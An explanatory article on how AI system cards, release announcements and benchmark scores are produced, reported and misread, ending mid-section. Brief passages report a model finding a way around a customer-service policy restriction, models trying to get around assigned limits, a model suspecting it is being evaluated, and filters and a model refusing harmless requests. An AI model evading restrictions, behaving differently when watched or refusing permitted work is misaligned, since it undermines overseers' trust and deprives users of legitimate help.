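# How AI System Cards and Release Announcements Are Read, and What They Leave Out

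## What AI companies publish when they release a model

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities from large amounts of training data. The best known are large language models, which answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out whole tasks. A company that releases a new model always publishes an announcement, usually with a table of test scores. It often also publishes a system card, a much longer document that covers the model's abilities, the safety tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing it. Some companies add a technical report or a separate risk report, and outside testers sometimes publish their own findings.

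The US company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, with most of this set. The announcement, the system card and a summary by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, all carry that date.

### The announcement and its scores

The company writes the announcement for customers, software developers and journalists, and publishes it at launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has an introduction and sections on performance and cost, safety, and availability. Much of it promotes the model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 does most jobs about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive model, and customers pay 40% less to run it than they paid for Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that a tester used it to convert 680,000 lines of code in under a day. The announcement links to the system card for safety testing details.

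The scores in an announcement come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, gives a model complex jobs to complete by typing commands to a computer. According to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic published scores of 66.4% for Opus 5.5, 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 52.3% for Opus 5. Anthropic also cautioned that among models this capable, differences on such tests have become a less reliable guide to differences in real use.

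A model by itself only produces output. To do a job on a computer, it needs software that passes its commands to the computer, returns the results, and controls how long it may continue and whether it gets another try. That software, together with the tools and prompts it supplies, is called the harness. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often the same models got facts wrong under two harnesses, one with a web-browsing tool and one without.

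Reasoning effort is the setting for how much computation a model may spend before it answers. Customers can change it, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) charts how performance changes with it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes Carl Bennett of Deloitte Consulting, whose firm used the models to review code. In his example, Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort caught 72% of known bugs, while Opus 5 at high effort caught 56%. A reader needs both settings to see that the newer model did better with less computation.

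A first-party result is a score that the model's developer measured, and a third-party result is one that someone else measured. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 itself, so those results are first-party, while METR's work on Opus 5.5 is third-party. One table can mix the two. For other companies' models, Anthropic generally took the figures in that card from the companies' publications or public leaderboards, and only sometimes ran the tests itself.

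A company may describe the same result differently in its announcement and its system card. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran a benchmark in which the model served customers under a written policy. The model lost points for finding a way around a restriction when the grading rules expected it to refuse. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) compares the two accounts. Anthropic called the behavior "loophole exploitation" in the card and said that clearer policy wording removed it, but in the announcement called it "creative problem solving" of the kind its customers had praised.

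### The longer documents

The developer also writes the system card, but for researchers, policymakers and others who want to inspect the evidence. It is also for regulators, now that some laws require publication. Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish the card with the model, but some companies publish theirs late or never.

Outside testers may supply part of a system card's text. METR (2026) describes how this worked for Opus 5.5. Under an unpaid agreement, METR got access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the version that went into the card.

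A card can change after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a log of corrections. On February 10, Anthropic lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a week later it updated another. The changes are tiny, but anyone who quotes a card should note which version they used.

In a technical report, a developer describes a model and its performance for other researchers, but doesn't always explain how it built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mostly covers the model's capabilities, limitations and safety. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, or how it had built the training data and trained the model, citing competition and safety.

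A risk report addresses the broader question of whether a company's models could cause catastrophic harm, and it may be published at a different time from a model. Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, after the system card. It published its August 2026 Risk Report before the September system cards, which refer back to the report and discuss what each new model changed. Someone who reads only one of those cards gets the conclusion and an update, but not the main argument, which is in the risk report.

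### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, the older form, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a structured record to accompany a trained model. It would list the model's version, its intended uses, the uses its makers ruled out, the data and measures behind its test results, and its known limitations. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, attribute the format's popularity to its adoption by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

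Many developers adopted model cards without completing them. Weixin Liang and co-authors examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those developers completed least often, according to The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026). Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics and found that developers concentrated on capability and reliability and said little about fairness, explainability or user autonomy.

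A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) credits both earlier ideas, "model cards and system cards", and explains that the card often covers the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card compares an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version OpenAI launched. OpenAI also engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. The card is about safety, and OpenAI described the model's abilities in the technical report, which also reprints the card. A commenter in *GPT-4* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, counted 98 pages for the report and 60 for the card and found the duplication confusing.

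Companies have never settled what "system" means in "system card". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, as The AI Research Center reports, uses the term for a disclosure about an entire AI system, often several models or other components working together. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits that definition well. It combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router, software that chose between them for each query. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. But OpenAI mainly tested the two large models separately and left the evaluations of others to an appendix. It did not rerun its safety tests on the "pro" setting, which uses more computation, because it judged the ordinary reasoning model's results a good enough proxy. A score in the card therefore applies to one component, which may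 not be the one that answered a given ChatGPT user's question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has the opposite arrangement, with one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those blocks relaxed, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model could do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public would encounter, and it marked which one each test used. Readers therefore need to check whether the safeguards were on for each result.

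Even a single company can use the terms inconsistently. In the correction log for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on one page, but a few lines further down it referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card".

### Inside the Claude Opus 5.5 card

The Opus 5.5 card follows the pattern of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier. The earlier card's contents list shows roughly how much space each topic gets.

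| Part | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Introduction: training data, who ran the tests |
| 2 | 31 | Catastrophic risks: weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| 3 | 14 | Cyberattack abilities and safeguards |
| 4 | 18 | Responses to harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| 5 | 13 | Safety when the model acts as an agent |
| 6 | 49 | Alignment: deception, rule-breaking, honesty |
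| 7 | 27 | Model welfare |
| 8 | 40 | Capabilities: the benchmark scores |
| 9 | 5 or more | Appendix |

The benchmarks that fill an announcement begin on page 166.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 opens with an executive summary that first covers the tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company also concluded that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It kept its assessment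 of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, at "low", and referred readers to the August risk report for the argument.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported. The company saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. For now, it has set its filters more cautiously than usual to guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and it acknowledged that the filters also stop some harmless requests. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity work in the released product to an older model, Opus 4.8.

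The results on harmful requests are mixed, as is typical in these documents. Compared with Opus 5, the new model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single dangerous questions, mainly ones about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Its score on election integrity fell by less than the margin of error.

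Agentic safety covers how a model behaves when it works in a coding tool or operates a computer. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it adds to the finished product. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also tested how well a model could plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a variant that had reduced safety training and is not sold. This variant was more capable at the task than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

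Anthropic tests alignment mainly through what it calls an automated behavioral audit, in which testers watch for misconduct in many simulated situations. Anthropic wrote of "thousands" of scenarios in its announcement, while Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports roughly 2,000. Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, and it tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. According to Exame, Anthropic also disclosed signs that the model often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

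Model welfare is the question of whether a model might have interests that deserve consideration. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and tracked expressions of distress during training and use. The Opus 5.5 card has a section on how the model regards its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz's *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026) discusses that section. The capabilities section follows, and in its summary Anthropic claims gains in coding, computer use, mathematics, science and long professional tasks, with results that equal or exceed those of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations.

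### How long the documents are

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards for the newsletter Free Systems. They put the total at roughly 476,000 words and the average system card at about 30,700, or some two hours of steady reading. These figures cannot cover the same set of documents, because the average across all 22 would be only about 21,600 words. The higher average probably covers only the documents that their publishers call system cards, and the remaining model cards are far shorter. At most 15 documents of 30,700 words would fit into the total, and if there were 15 system cards, the other seven documents would average only about 2,200 words.

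Free Systems has since turned the material into a set of trading cards, one for each model. *Model Cards* lists 28 models, two of which, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, share a system card. It gives the length of GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI's longest in the collection, as 28,000 words.

Anthropic's documents are the longest on average. Mowshowitz, who had just read two of them, called them "giant doorstops" in *GPT 5.5* (2026) and found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 stingy by comparison. Campsie and colleagues found that developers report anywhere from a handful of quantitative tests to dozens, and that some give most of their space to benchmarks while others give it to safety evaluations or the decision to release.

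## How the press, the public and buyers use the figures

Few people will spend two hours reading a system card. Most hear about a new model from a news story, a chart on social media or a colleague. They usually learn only one or two scores, and tend not to learn the conditions under which the model was tested.

### How a score loses its conditions

In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI said GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the US bar exam, which people must pass to practise law. It estimated that this score was around the 90th percentile of test takers. Researchers from outside the company helped run the exam.

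Journalists shortened this straight away. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a Forbes story from launch day as an example of how reporters pass on benchmark results. The story's headline was that GPT-4 beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. It leaves out that the exam was simulated, that the percentile was an estimate and who ran the test. It also calls the test takers lawyers, though most of them weren't yet.

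OpenAI also published the percentiles as a bar chart comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor on a long list of exams. Anyone who shares the chart can easily crop out the caption, in which OpenAI explained that it had used the low end of each percentile range.

Someone who saw only the headline or the chart could easily believe that GPT-4 knew more law than nine lawyers in ten. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that the percentile depended heavily on the comparison group. OpenAI's estimate matched results from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 would rank around the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and around the 48th among people who passed.

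Some reporters keep the caveats. Exame's story on Claude Opus 5.5 reported Anthropic's own warning along with the Terminal-Bench scores. Other stories leave out even the basics. *The AI stories we tell* (2026), an account of a Reuters Institute event on AI and news, quotes Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center on journalists' habit of writing "AI" without explaining which technology they mean. Readers of such a story can't look up any score it reports, because they don't know which model the score belongs to.

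### Commentators who read the whole card

A few specialists read the cards in full and write about them for people who don't. One of the best known, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes long passages from a card and adds his own judgement after each, sometimes over several posts for a single release. This is how he caught the mismatch between two Anthropic documents in their accounts of Opus 4.5's customer service test.

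Mowshowitz's readers still depend on what he selects, and he has strong views. He thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he examines companies' safety claims closely. But he quotes the original text, so readers can check his judgement against it, which they can't do with a chart. His posts are long and mainly serve people who already follow the subject closely. The trading cards from Free Systems are quicker to read, but they reduce each model to a few facts.

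### What studies of news coverage have found

Most research on how the press covers AI looks at the tone of the articles and the people they quote. In his 2024 review of this work, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take claims about AI at face value, though most of the research he reviewed is older than ChatGPT. The institute's 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, covered eight months of articles in six UK outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did, and the articles frequently amplified companies' self-interested claims.

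João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had claimed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Journalists presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, and in all three papers they compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still thinks the coverage served the big technology companies, because it gave too little space to people who want to resist the technology.

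*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles published in three leading US newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious and focused more on current uses than on distant futures. However, articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. That may apply to many launch-day stories, since few outsiders have used a model by then. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares news narratives across countries, also describes a cautionary bias in North America.

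Nielsen can be right about where stories come from and Vicsek and colleagues about their tone, because a journalist can write a wary article that starts from a company's announcement and uses the company's numbers. None of these studies measured how often reporters give the test conditions along with a score, and there seems to be no content analysis from 2025 or 2026 that does. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) comes closest, but it analyses the companies' announcements rather than the news stories about them.

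### What the public thinks about the pace of AI

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, in a poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The poll measures whether people approve of the pace, and someone could think AI is improving slowly and still want it to slow down.

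Other polls have the same problem. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, with 16% unsure. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, comes closest to measuring perceived speed. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but that answer depends on what each person had expected.

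The polls also differ on who is most worried. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast", and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. YouGov (2026) found a much smaller party gap, 71% to 66%, and its younger respondents were slightly more likely to be content with the pace.

None of these questions shows whether benchmark scores affect anyone's opinion. The people the Los Angeles Times quoted talked about other things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, spoke about self-driving trucks taking his job and about the film *Terminator*.

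### Experiments on scores and wording

No one appears to have run a controlled experiment on how ordinary readers interpret the comparison tables in release announcements. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It recruited 162 people in the US and assigned each person one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Participants first saw a web page with the model's name, its release year, and its scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of related models.

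A third of the participants saw the page for the model they were about to use. Another third saw the page for a stronger model, such as GPT-5's page when they had GPT-3.5, and the rest saw the page for a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

Before using a model, people who had seen an inflated page rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.33 for those who had seen an accurate page and 4.79 for those who had seen an understated one. Underselling a model therefore lowered expectations more than overselling raised them. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though the people with inflated pages were, by design, using weaker models on average than those with understated pages.

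The page had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were actually using. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

GPT-5 gave the quality scores, which correlated only weakly with human ratings (about 0.3), though the human raters agreed with each other no better. Morabito and colleagues also argue that their result casts doubt on public leaderboards based on users' votes. That seems a stretch for the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until people have voted, one of the remedies the researchers recommend.

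Wording alone seems to matter less. Critics often argue that describing AI in human terms makes it sound more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the US between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of adapted articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products.

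The researchers made two versions of each set of articles. In one, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also had a fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about AI catastrophes, to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

Hou and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured human-like wording making no difference for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. The outcomes included who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace human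 workers.

The catastrophe articles did make people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is very strong. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which could explain some of the shift. Even so, the experiment suggests that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its choice of verbs, and that an alarming safety anecdote in the news could have a real effect on opinion.

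Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one session can't show the effects of years of exposure. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using metaphors for AI collected from about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Over that period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer on the researchers' scales. The survey doesn't show whether the change came from using chatbots, from news coverage or from something else.

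### GPT-5 and the opposite mistake

The bar exam headline made a model sound better than it was. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people made the opposite mistake and concluded from one launch that AI progress was stalling.

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. But some of the charts in the launch presentation had errors, and the router that chose between GPT-5's models failed for part of the first day, which Altman admitted made the product seem "way dumber". Many users were also angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model they liked, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. Within a week, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this.

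The scores seemed to support that reading. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3, its previous reasoning model. But o3 was only four months old. GPT-4o, released in May 2024 and still the model many ChatGPT users knew, had scored 30.8%. OpenAI had released so many models in between that each step looked small, although the total improvement in 15 months was large.

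Some benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the top that the results no longer separated them. Without using other software, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a set of problems from a US high school mathematics competition. No later model could beat that by more than 5.4 points, however much better it was at mathematics. Baack and colleagues found that AIME 2025 was the most popular benchmark in the announcements of 2025, so one of the figures readers saw most often could show little further progress.

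Mowshowitz argued that month that people were overreacting. Many had overrated the Chinese company DeepSeek after it released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and he thought the same forces were now working against OpenAI. He worried that officials in Washington would wrongly conclude that AI progress was slowing.

Later releases showed that it wasn't. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, with a 50% success rate. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was nearly five hours, with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 followed ten months later, and Anthropic reported a one-day code conversion at its launch.

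### Are the scores mainly marketing?

Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks in announcements are less standard measurements than "narrative devices" that companies choose to tell a story of progress. They collected 231 benchmarks from 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release, so a reader often has nothing to compare a score with.

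Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. Elon Musk's company xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies also seemed to keep using tests after they were criticised. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, had answers that published research contradicts. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report, although use of a new test would probably have grown during the year anyway.

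Branford and Kraft go further, arguing that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public into seeing AI as increasingly human-like and make outsiders feel unable to judge it. Their best evidence is two cases of bad practice. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. And OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test built by Epoch AI, but neither organization disclosed this until OpenAI had announced its o3 score. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

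These cases show that companies select their scores and sometimes manipulate them. They don't show that the scores are uninformative, and neither paper measured what readers came to believe. Releases also share more tests than the long list of one-off tests suggests. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the releases Baack and colleagues analysed, and 74.5% of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. A company can leave out a test it does badly on, but competitors and independent testers can still run it.

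The experiment by Morabito and colleagues offers some evidence that large gaps in public rankings predict results on everyday tasks that have little to do with formal tests. They used the rankings to sort their models into three levels, with GPT-3.5 at the bottom of the OpenAI group and GPT-5 at the top. People using the higher-ranked models produced better messages and acronyms, even though many had been misled about which model they had. But the rankings explained only about 7% of the variation in results, even with models released years apart, so there is no reason to expect users to notice a lead of one or two points.

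### How buyers use scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the US, including engineers, researchers, policy staff, a nurse and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could rule a model out, and one interviewee called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project, but a high score was rarely enough to get a model launched. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark.

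The academics were more willing to rely on scores, since a higher score can be enough to publish a paper. People building products needed to know whether a model would work for their own customers, and a comparison with last year's model doesn't show that. One engineer likened a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy had led people to expect.

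Many of the interviewees therefore built their own tests or had people try the models by hand. The sample is small and dates from September 2024, but companies still do this, as Deloitte did when it compared how well Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 catch bugs.

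## Working out what one headline score measured

A business can try a model on its own work before paying for it, but everyone else depends on published scores. To interpret a score, they need to know how the testers produced it. Eight questions cover most of what matters: which benchmark and version, which part of it, which copy of the model, which harness and tools, how much reasoning effort and how many attempts, how the graders marked the work, who ran the test, and what faults people have found in the test.

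Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The results table on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%. In October 2025, when the index was new, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz called the gain large and important, and thought it was enough by itself to show that the model could handle tasks that used to be impossible.

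The table below shows what a reader can work out from that page and the 2025 paper that introduced the index. Anthropic refers readers to the Fable 5.2 system card for its methods, so a reader would look there next for anything missing.

| Question | What the two documents give for the 41.3% | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | Remote Labor Index, with no version number | Mostly |
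| Part of the test | Probably all 240 projects | Partly |
| Copy of the model | Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on; no snapshot | Partly |
| Harness and tools | Nothing | No |
| Effort and attempts | High effort; no number of attempts | Partly |
| Grading | The 2025 method, but no details for this run | Partly |
| Who ran the test | Nothing | No |
| Known faults | The limits that the test's makers listed in 2025 | Partly |

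### What the Remote Labor Index counts

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, built the index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering these samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans, product designs, audio editing and data analysis. Each comes with the written brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer 11.5 hours or more, and the median price was $200.

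An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. The main measure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% therefore means it met that standard on about 99 of 240 projects.

The 41.3% score doesn't represent all freelance work, let alone all remote jobs. The projects come from 23 of the freelance platform Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with the client or being part of a team, work whose results take time to show, and work that graders couldn't easily check in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They warn that even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people on the kinds of work they excluded. The headline of a mid-2026 story in The Decoder, *AI agents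 can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, omits these limits, although the story itself explains that there are 240 projects.

A different test of real work gave a much less favourable result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two results are compatible because the tasks and standards differ, but someone who had seen only one would have a one-sided idea of what Fable 5.2 can do.

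Anthropic gives version numbers for many of the tests in its table but not for this one. The set has probably not changed since the 2025 paper, because The Decoder's mid-2026 description also has 240 projects worth about $144,000.

### Which part of the test, and which measure

A benchmark's name often covers several different tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, point out that people usually report a result as a model, a benchmark name and a score, and that this hides the structure inside most benchmarks. They propose tracing each score through five levels:

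- The family is a group of related benchmarks, such as the several versions of SWE-bench.
- The composite, if there is one, is a collection that combines several benchmarks under one name.
- The benchmark is a single test with its own questions and scoring method.
- The split is a portion of that test, such as the algebra problems.
- The metric is the scoring rule.

Reuel and colleagues use the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of tests built from competition problems. The score comes from a composite published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. It measures accuracy on the advanced mathematics split of MATH-500, a shorter version of the test, so it can't be compared directly with a result for the full MATH set, which covers different questions. Reuel and colleagues applied their method to more than 100,000 published results and found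 that nearly all lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test.

The last two levels can change a score a lot. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 gets 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. A label in small type reads "offline set, partial". The offline set is the split, and "partial" means the model gets credit for partly finished tasks. According to Mowshowitz, the score is 55% under the strict rule.

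The Remote Labor Index doesn't belong to a family of benchmarks or a composite score, but it is less clear which of its projects the scores cover. Mazeika and colleagues published ten projects and kept 230 private, and they wrote that they use the private ones to measure performance. But the scores seem to include all 240. The 2025 record of 2.5% is exactly six projects out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. All four scores in Anthropic's table also fit 240 (99, 51, 50 and 43 projects), and two of them don't fit 230. One mid-2026 score, 16.1% for the earlier Fable 5, doesn't fit 240, so the count may not have been the same in every round.

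Besides the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues calculate two other metrics for the index, an Elo rating based on direct comparisons of two AIs' work and the total price of the projects an agent completed. The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. In 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it had mostly succeeded on cheap ones. Anthropic reports only the percentage of projects completed, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5.2's 99 or so successes were also mostly cheap projects.

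### Which copy of the model

A company may train several versions of a model under one name. A copy saved at a particular moment is called a snapshot, and the snapshot the testers used may differ from the one customers get.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that the model had an Elo rating of 1417 on LMArena, the site that runs Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Meta said in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and voters liked its long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena added it to the rankings a few days later. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model.

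Meta's score was genuine, but it came from a model nobody could download. Readers could have noticed this on launch day by checking whether the name next to the score exactly matched the product's name.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as the 5.1 pair did, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic states in a footnote to its table that Fable scores are with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, and the 41.3% has no note saying otherwise. When the safeguards flag a request, an older model answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), so a Fable score can include answers from those models.

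That probably makes little difference on freelance design and video projects, but it affected other tests of Fable 5, the first model in the series. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked at or near the top of several tests when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions in its place, and much lower when testers counted refusals as failures.

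Anthropic's page doesn't identify which snapshot was tested on the Remote Labor Index, and there was more than one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research and development than the version Anthropic released. Figures can also name the wrong model. Two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

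### The harness and its tools

Mazeika and colleagues don't require any particular harness, and they ran GPT-5 with two. It scored 1.7% with one that let it type commands and 0.8% with one that let it operate a computer through the screen. The scores differ by only two projects, but they put the higher one in their main table and the lower one in an appendix.

The choice of harness can change scores far more for today's models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2's score as 79% with the test's standard harness and 97.7% with one supplied by the model's developer. The first figure is more useful for comparing models, and the second for estimating what a well-equipped model can do.

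Scores also depend on whether the model can use tools. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fable 5.2 scores 73% without tools and 92% with them. Anthropic put the lower figure in its table, labelled "no tools".

It doesn't say which harness was used for the Remote Labor Index, which makes the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% harder to interpret. Manus, a finished product with its own harness, set the 2025 record, and Opus 4.6 set a later one running in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's software for office tasks. Some of the progress since 2025 may have come from better harnesses, but the published figures don't show how much.

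### Reasoning effort and attempts

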